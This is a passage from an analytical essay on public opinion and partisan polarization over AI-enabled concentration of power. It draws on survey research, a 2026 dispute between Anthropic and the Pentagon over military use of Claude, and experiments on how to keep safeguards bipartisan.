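The partisan gap on the NSA programs also shrank, from 38 points to 12. The political scientist John Sides (2013) attributed the muted difference to support for the program from leaders of both parties, as Zaller's mainstream effect would predict. In July, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against curbing the program, with both parties split. A Pew Research Center (2013) survey that month found that 57% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans approved of the program. But about the same share of each party (42% and 43%) worried more that antiterrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil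 liberties than that they had not gone far enough to protect the country. Republicans and Democrats could share a concern about government power while disagreeing about a program run by a Democrat.

### Do people oppose power on principle?

In *No Blank Check* (2022), Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski make the best case that Americans care about limits on presidential power. They report surveys and experiments on presidents who act alone instead of going through Congress. Americans generally disliked this. Support was higher among people who approved of the current president but low overall, and opposition was connected to belief in the rule of law. Presidents who acted alone also lost public approval, even among people who liked the resulting policy.

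Other researchers see less principle in how people judge uses of power. In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner found that people judged a president's unilateral actions mainly by their party and by whether they liked the policy. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022), Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay found that Americans in both parties were more supportive of measures that would weaken democratic checks when their own party would be in power. The researchers call this democratic hypocrisy and connect it to how threatening people find the other party.

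These findings are compatible, because support can be low in both parties and still differ between them. Suppose 30% of the president's party and 10% of the other party want the president to be able to ignore a court ruling. Most people in both parties oppose this, as Reeves and Rogowski would expect, but there is still a 20-point gap, which would reverse if the other party won the next election. This principled opposition matters because it gives safeguards majority support to start from, even in the president's own party.

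Disapproval restrains a leader only if it changes how people act. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates. They varied the candidates' parties and policies, and gave some an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or prosecuting journalists who accuse them of misconduct.

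An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by about 11.7% on average, but by only about 3.5% when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections. When the only alternative was to vote for the other party, about 13% of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's undemocratic candidate. Democrats and Republicans were about equally prone to being more lenient toward their own party's undemocratic candidates than toward the other party's. Svolik and colleagues later ran similar experiments in seven European countries, where tolerance for undemocratic candidates was concentrated on the illiberal right and among people who took little interest in politics.

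A 3.5% penalty would defeat a candidate in a very close race but not in a safe seat. The penalty for using AI to concentrate power might be smaller still. Graham and Svolik told people plainly what each candidate intended to do, whereas a president who transferred police work to AI systems would probably call it a way to cut crime and save money. Voters in the president's party would first have to decide whether the accusation of concentrating power was true, and their party's leaders would be telling them it wasn't.

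### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense tested some of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to accept the department's terms.

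Amodei argued that AI had enabled surveillance that the law did not yet address, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. In a later statement, Anthropic added that operational decisions were the military's responsibility, not a private company's.

The Pentagon argued that the restrictions were unnecessary and improper, according to *Dario Amodei says ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it or in weapons that operated without human involvement. He also said that no company should dictate how the military made operational decisions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to "personally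 control the US Military."

Both sides were therefore warning about unaccountable power. Anthropic's supporters could worry about a government able to watch everyone, and the Pentagon's supporters about a company executive overruling an elected government.

At first, politicians did not divide cleanly along party lines. Toropin and O'Brien quote criticism of the Pentagon from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, and from Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who said Anthropic was "trying to do their best to help us from ourselves." Tillis was not running for reelection, so he did not risk losing a primary.

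The administration that Anthropic had warned about told Republicans that the warning came from the left. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, calling the company "woke" and "leftwing" (Ma, 2026). He said a "radical left" company would not dictate how the military fights (Business Today, 2026). Parnell had already blamed "leftists in the media" for the claims about surveillance, according to Common Dreams.

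The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 4, which stopped the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations (Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.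 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant one. Supporters of either side can cite a court that agreed with them.

### Polls before and after Trump's order

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25, after Hegseth's ultimatum but two days before Trump's order. The technology policy think tank ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). From March 6 to 9, YouGov (2026) asked about the dispute. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12 for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

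| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution | ITIF, February | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used | ITIF, February | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous | ITIF, February | 63% | 45% | 18 |
| Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | ITIF, February | 57% | 29% | 28 |
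| AI companies should be able to restrict military use | YouGov, March | 64% | 24% | 40 |
| Side with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research, March | 78% | 14% | 64 |

In answers given on the same day in February, Democrats and Republicans agreed almost completely on the constitutional principle but were 28 points apart on whether the government should be able to force AI companies to comply. Trump's order can't explain that gap. Some of it may come from loyalty to the administration, which was already threatening Anthropic in public, and some from older attitudes to the military. Republicans were also more than twice as likely as Democrats to favor developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons (35% compared with 16%).

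Between the February and March polls, the partisan gap over whether companies could set limits grew from 15 points to 40, but overall opinion looks almost unchanged. Among people who chose a side, about 65% supported the companies in February and 64% in March. We would expect this pattern if elite cues had moved the parties' supporters in opposite directions.

However, the pollsters asked different questions. Morning Consult mentioned domestic surveillance, which worries many Republicans, while YouGov asked about restrictions on the military, which many Republicans admire. That difference alone could have widened the gap without changing the overall result much. Nobody seems to have asked the same question before and after Trump's order, so we can't tell from these two polls how much he influenced opinion.

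The gap between the parties was widest when Change Research named Hegseth. Republicans sided with him over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, while only 4% of Democrats sided with him. These figures contradict Change Research's summary, which says that support for Anthropic held across party lines. People were now choosing between a company and a member of Trump's cabinet, and many may have answered according to their feelings about Hegseth.

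Republicans were less supportive of the administration's position when asked specifically about citizens' data. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters from March 6 to 8, 52% of Republicans thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing Americans' personal data (Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026)). Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, and the word "unrestricted" probably increased opposition. But the result suggests that Trump's order a week earlier had not persuaded most Republicans to accept AI surveillance itself.

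Most Democrats and Republicans also agreed on an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. After CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, presented people with arguments for and against a treaty, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favored it. The proposal would bind every country that signed it, so people could support it without opposing the president.

Trump's label doesn't seem to have damaged Anthropic's general reputation among Republicans, since Axios reported only a 1-point partisan gap that May. Many people may never have heard the label. Two days before the order, 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and 12% had heard a lot.

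The dispute fits the idea that Republicans and Democrats can both fear surveillance and still divide over a real case once it involves a president. But this is only one case, and the accused administration was Republican. The response to surveillance under Obama suggests that some Democrats would also become more tolerant of surveillance if their own president were in office.

### What surveys have not asked

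No survey appears to measure opinion on AI-enabled power concentration. The closest questions are about surveillance, weapons and the influence of companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes voters who think AI companies have too much influence on lawmakers and who don't trust either party to rein in AI. But a company can have too much influence through ordinary lobbying, and someone who objects to that may not have considered whether a president or an executive could use AI to escape control altogether.

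A better survey would describe a specific act and vary who commits it. Some respondents might read that a Democratic president plans to replace federal police with AI systems that obey only the White House, others that a Republican president does, and others that the head of an AI company does. The issue would have a broad base of principled opposition if Democrats and Republicans both rejected the plan whoever proposed it, but not if each group objected mainly to the other party's president.

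## What could keep AI-enabled power concentration out of party conflict, and at what cost?

Nobody has tested ways to stop Democrats and Republicans from dividing over AI-enabled power concentration. The best evidence comes from experiments on COVID-19, climate change and unfamiliar technologies. Most measured how a short message changed people's opinions a few minutes later, so they are more useful for identifying promising measures than for predicting how well any of them would work.

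### Who should give the warning?

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole et al., 2022) reports an August 2020 experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Britain, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic. One put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, and the other put economic recovery first, with a six-month lockdown and fewer restrictions. The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts from bodies such as the World Health Organization. People then rated the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

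Among people who identified with one side, average support was 1.00 for plans from their own side's politicians, 0.99 for plans from experts, 0.93 for plans from the coalition and 0.66 for plans from the other side's politicians. Politicians who formed a coalition therefore lost almost no support among their own voters, and they gained the equivalent of about 5 points on a 100-point scale among the other side's voters. The effect of politicians' cues was not significantly larger in the United States than elsewhere. It was largest in Sweden and Italy and almost absent in Britain.

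Flores and colleagues interviewed 2,463 of the Americans again around the November 2020 presidential election, this time about plans for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats' average support was 1.13 for plans from Joe Biden and Democratic policymakers, and −0.15 for plans from Donald Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans' average support was 1.36 for plans from Trump's side and −0.05 for plans from Biden's. Both gaps equal more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Among all respondents, support averaged 0.96 for plans from experts or a coalition and 0.49 for plans from one party. However, people seem to have been a little less enthusiastic about a coalition's plans than about those of their own leaders.

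People in the seven countries also liked and trusted experts more than their own side's politicians. Experts could use that trust to settle technical questions about AI, such as whether a model has a secret loyalty, but they have no special authority on whether a president has taken too much power. Many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them, so they have a stake in the answers.

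Telling people that experts agree doesn't always increase support for a policy either. *A Research Agenda for Climate Change Communication and Public Opinion* (Druckman, Bayes and Bolsen, 2019) reviews research on telling people that climate scientists overwhelmingly accept human-caused warming. These messages made people more aware of the agreement, but several studies found no direct effect on support for climate policies, particularly among Republicans. Experts have no comparable consensus on AI-enabled power concentration.

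Campaigners have a harder time than experts, because politicians will want to know whose side the campaigners are on. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that what aides now tell policymakers about AI safety advocates often undermines the advocates' claim to offer neutral information. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that advocates keep quiet about immigration, the Middle East and anything else their main aim doesn't require them to discuss. It argues that every such opinion makes the whole movement less credible to people who don't already agree. Advocates give up little by following this advice, but it can't stop opponents from attaching a party label to the movement.

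A bipartisan coalition avoids some of these problems because each party's voters can see someone from their own side in it. In May 2026, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden's, wrote a joint New York Times article calling for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Few voters have heard of either adviser, so the article was probably more useful as a signal to Congress than to the public.

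Congress has also passed an AI-related law with support from both parties. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that it had sponsors from both parties in the Senate and the support of the First Lady. But neither party had reason to defend the people this law punishes, whereas a law against AI-enabled power concentration might restrain a president whom half of Congress supports.

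The most persuasive critic of a president is probably someone from the president's own party. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) compared corrections from different partisan sources and found that Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most persuasive. Republican endorsements of masks and vaccines also had some success. Such critics are rare because they risk their careers. Former cabinet members, retired generals and politicians who aren't seeking reelection, like Thom Tillis, have less to lose.

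This approach could easily fail. A president can call the critic a traitor, and supporters may then stop seeing the critic as one of their own. In the infrastructure experiment, opposition from Republicans in Congress barely weakened Trump's influence over Republican voters, so one or two dissenters would probably not be enough.

### Before anyone knows who will govern

Levendusky argues that leaders influence opinion most when an issue is new, before people know where they themselves or the parties stand. If so, a joint commitment by the parties would do the most good before either had made AI-enabled power concentration its own issue. The British parties' early agreement on climate change, which shaped policy for 17 years, supports this.

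Another reason to act early applies to power concentration but did not apply to climate change. Before an election, neither party knows whether it will soon be restraining its own president or its opponent's. Suppose Congress passed a rule in 2027 that took effect at the January 2029 inauguration. Each party could see it as protection against the other's candidate. Both would have less reason to support it once they knew who had won.

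The drawback is that the rule would leave the current president unrestrained for two years. It would also be less attractive to a party confident of winning. A commitment politicians make while nobody is paying attention may mean little, as some of the early agreement on state AI laws probably did. A recorded vote on a specific rule is better evidence of commitment than a statement of principle.

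Asking for commitments could itself start party conflict. If one party's leaders announce their support first, the other party's leaders may see an advantage in refusing. Campaigners could reduce this risk by collecting commitments privately from both parties and publishing them together.

Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political donations could also keep coming fights over AI legislation from becoming partisan if they reached candidates across the political spectrum. But narrow and conspicuous spending would provoke opposition, and heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. A few rich donors funding a campaign against concentrated power would also be easy to ridicule.

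### What the safeguard says

The content of a proposal can matter more than who makes it. In the seven-country experiment, average support was 1.26 for the public health plan and 0.49 for the economic plan. That gap was more than twice the gap in support between plans from people's own side and plans from the other side. Politicians' cues also divided people less over the more popular plan. A safeguard that most people in both parties already like may therefore be harder to make partisan.

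Most Americans in both parties dislike presidents who escape the usual checks, although they are more lenient towards a president from their own party. A rule that binds whoever governs appeals to that shared dislike. Examples from both parties and from companies help people see that the rule isn't aimed at one politician.

The choice of remedy can affect whether the issue becomes partisan, because Democrats are generally more willing than Republicans to regulate business. People can support limits on the government's use of AI without changing their views on business regulation. Congress could require warrants, records of who gave each order, or inspectors who report to both parties. Supporters can also choose which existing debate to join, as the supporters of Idaho's criminal justice software bill did.

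For example, a rule could require every AI system that the police or the military use to keep a record of who gave it each order, and require independent inspectors to check that it won't obey unlawful orders. The table describes this rule in two ways.

| | More likely to divide the parties | Less likely to divide the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Stop the President's Robot Police Act | Lawful Orders Act |
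| Reason given | This president can't be trusted with AI | Nobody should be able to command armed AI without checks |
| Examples | Only the current administration | Surveillance under Bush and Obama, and a company that hides a secret loyalty in a model |
| Presented as | Part of one party's program, such as regulating AI companies or shrinking federal agencies | A limit on government power, like a search warrant |
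| Sponsors | The president's opponents | Senior members of both parties |

This comparison is an inference from research on other issues, and nobody has tested the two versions. Researchers could show each version to people chosen at random, telling some that the president is a Democrat and others that the president is a Republican. The second version should produce a smaller partisan gap whichever party the president belongs to.

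Even if it did, the president could still call the bill a partisan attack, and many supporters would hear that before they heard what the bill said. The neutral version might also fail because people could support the Lawful Orders Act while assuming it had nothing to do with their own party's president. People who are already alarmed may find the blander version less worth campaigning for.

### Warning people in advance

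People may be better able to resist a misleading argument if they know it is coming. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018) describes an experiment on this that Bolsen and Druckman published in 2015. They use "politicization" to mean stressing the uncertainty in science to cast doubt on what scientists agree about. Companies and campaign groups may do this as well as party leaders.

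In the experiment, researchers asked 2,484 Americans about either fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, or carbon nanotubes, a material with possible uses in energy. They randomly varied what people read first. The table shows average support for each technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
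| Politicized information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning, then politicized information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicized information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

The warning preserved most of the benefit of the scientific information, while a correction afterwards only returned support to about where it would have been if people had read nothing. The finding that the warning worked better than the correction is more believable than the size of the effects, which is suspiciously large. Politicization lowered support for fracking by almost 4 points on a seven-point scale, while most of the party cues described earlier would move opinion by a fraction of a point on the same scale.

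Warnings also failed on an issue that was already partisan. In July 2014, the same researchers showed 924 Democrats and Republicans a statement about scientists' agreement on climate change. The statement made most groups more likely to accept that humans cause warming, but not Republicans who knew a lot about energy and politics. Among less knowledgeable people in both parties, a politicizing claim removed that effect, and neither a warning nor a correction restored it.

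Most people know little about AI-enabled power concentration, which makes it more like carbon nanotubes than climate change, so a warning might still work. The warning could be that leaders in either party who are accused of escaping the usual checks will probably call the accusations partisan, and that people should ask whether independent inspectors have examined the evidence.

Such a warning could lower support by creating an impression of controversy, as happened in the experiment on HPV vaccine requirements. It could also teach people to dismiss every denial, including those from leaders who have done nothing wrong. The advice to look for independent evidence is safer than a general warning about politicians' motives, because it also protects people against false accusations.

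### Mistaken beliefs about the other party

People may avoid a position because they wrongly think only the other party holds it. Van Boven and colleagues found that Americans exaggerated how strongly each party would oppose the other's climate proposals. Republicans who want limits on AI surveillance might be more willing to say so if they learned that many other Republicans want them too.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a conversation contradicts people's beliefs about the parties. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, described their position on it, and then discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it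 agreed or disagreed with the participant. Varying the two separately would be hard with human partners, because someone from the other party usually disagrees.

A chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant produced the biggest changes. Compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion, these participants ended with a 5.3-point smaller gap between their feelings towards the two parties (the average gap at the start was 47.5). They also saw the parties as 9.6 points closer on the issue (the average perceived gap at the start was 49.5). A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them had smaller effects, which were statistically significant only among Democrats. It worked mainly by making people feel colder towards their own party.

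Participants did not change their own views on the issue, which isn't a weakness if the aim is to stop people who already agree from splitting along party lines. A more serious problem is that only one effect remained when 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

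The conversations that contradicted people's expectations were also less satisfying than those with a like-minded chatbot, so few people would seek them out. A company that used its chatbots to change how millions of people saw the parties would also have the kind of influence that critics of concentrated power fear. Publishing poll results that show agreement between the parties is less intrusive. But it is honest only while the parties agree, so it can help prevent a division but can't undo one.

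### The case for party conflict

Some people think avoiding party conflict is a mistake. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, want AI to become an election issue. They point out that most voters want more regulation, but Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the industry what it wanted. They think candidates in either party have an opportunity to campaign against the harms of AI, including the growing political influence of technology companies. Parties can raise money, recruit volunteers and get people to vote. If they don't campaign on an issue, lobbyists may decide it instead.

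Clear differences between the parties may also help voters choose. In November 2007, Levendusky asked 1,763 Democrats and Republicans about five obscure issues, such as whether private firms should employ air traffic controllers. Some first saw diagrams showing the two parties' members of Congress overlapping on each issue, and others saw diagrams showing the parties united and far apart. Each party leaned the same way in both versions. People who saw the parties far apart were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to take their party's position strongly. They were also about 31% more likely to do so on both issues in any given pair. Levendusky argues that people with more consistent opinions are better at picking the candidate who shares their views.

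The experiment didn't measure voting. It also counted people as following their party only if they gave strong answers, and politicians in the second set of diagrams held stronger positions, so some people may just have copied the strength of their party's position. Levendusky acknowledges a more pessimistic reading, in which voters' consistency only shows how easily leaders could manipulate them. This is especially worrying for AI-enabled power concentration, because the best protection is voters who object when their own party's leader goes too far.

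Strict balance between the parties can also mislead people. Suppose one party's president has put police AI systems under the White House's sole control, and the other party's candidate has made a vague remark about doing the same. A campaigner who criticizes both equally implies that they are equally dangerous. Whoever is in office usually has the most opportunity to abuse power, so always criticizing both sides equally tends to protect the governing party.

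The search for allies can also conflict with honesty. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a left-right split over AI would be a serious problem and suggests ways to interest people on the right. But it rejects pretending to hold conservative views to win them over.

The main reply is that one party's opposition could be disastrous. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on the same forum, argues that if one party completely opposed AI safety measures, there would be little long-term hope of averting AI's dangers. The post is about AI safety in general, but the argument is even stronger for power concentration, since the party opposing safeguards might be the one whose leader was evading them.

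Most of the objections are to staying silent, which isn't necessary to keep an issue out of party conflict. Parties can campaign on an issue without taking opposite sides, as Labour and the Conservatives did in Britain when each tried to look greener than the other. Campaigners can also hold every president and company to the same standard and criticize whoever fails to meet it, even when that means criticizing only one party. They will be more credible if they have already criticized the other party for something similar, but they may have to accept some conflict to tell the truth.

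Arguments could still change minds if the issue became partisan, since messages can persuade people even when their party's leader disagrees. Avoiding party conflict is therefore worth some compromise over wording, timing and spokespeople, but not silence about a real abuse.

### When is one party enough?

Safeguards against a sitting president usually need support from both parties. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and presidents have reason to veto a bill that would limit their power. Overriding a veto or proposing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of each chamber, and removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate. One party rarely has such large majorities.

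A safeguard also needs support from both parties if it has to survive a change of government. Laws passed by one party sometimes last. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act in 2010, but it survived Republican attempts to repeal it in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost their health insurance. But Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy on their own in 2022, and Republicans ended or cut many of them in 2025. Few people would notice if Congress stopped inspecting police AI systems, so a safeguard passed by one party would have few defenders when the other took over.

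One party may be enough where it controls a state government, as Democrats did when Colorado passed its insurance law. A party that controls one chamber of Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse to fund a program. Any party can also refuse, without anyone else's agreement, to nominate candidates who won't accept limits on their own power.

Acting without the other party makes most sense when the benefit can't easily be reversed. If one party's investigation reveals a secret loyalty in a military AI system, the other party can't undo the disclosure. Acting alone also makes sense when the danger is imminent. If a president were about to put the police under AI systems that obeyed only the White House, it would be better to pass or enforce a partisan rule now than to wait a year for a coalition. When the danger is still years away, it is usually worth taking the time to build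 one.

### Signs that the parties are dividing

Politicians will probably divide before voters do, as they seem to have done over COVID-19, so the earliest signs of party conflict should appear among politicians. Jacobson and colleagues describe three changes that made agreement on AI policy harder after 2022. AI became linked to issues already associated with one party, lobbying became more coordinated, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

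| Sign | Where to look | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Each party describes the danger in different words | Speeches, posts and bills | The parties may stress different things without disagreeing |
| Bills have sponsors from only one party | Congress and state legislatures | Another part of the bill may be the problem |
| The gap is widest among people who follow politics closely | Polls that measure political attention | Attentive people may be reasoning from their own values |
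| Naming a politician changes people's answers more than it used to | Repeated survey experiments | Feelings about that politician may have changed |
| Fewer people say that neither party would handle the issue better | Repeated polls with the same wording | One party may have become more popular in general |
| Views on the issue begin to predict views on unrelated ones, such as gun control | Surveys that cover many subjects | Different kinds of people may have started to answer surveys |

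No single sign is conclusive, but several together would be hard to dismiss. The third is one of the most informative, because Zaller's model predicts it and because a small gap across the whole public could hide a large one among attentive people.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect a gap between Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely. If a poll of 1,000 people includes 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, and a quarter of each follow politics closely, researchers are comparing two groups of 100. The margin of error on the gap between them is about 14 points. Halving that margin would take a poll of about 4,000 people, or several smaller polls with the same questions. Researchers would also need to run the first poll before a well-known politician takes up the issue, to have a baseline for later results.
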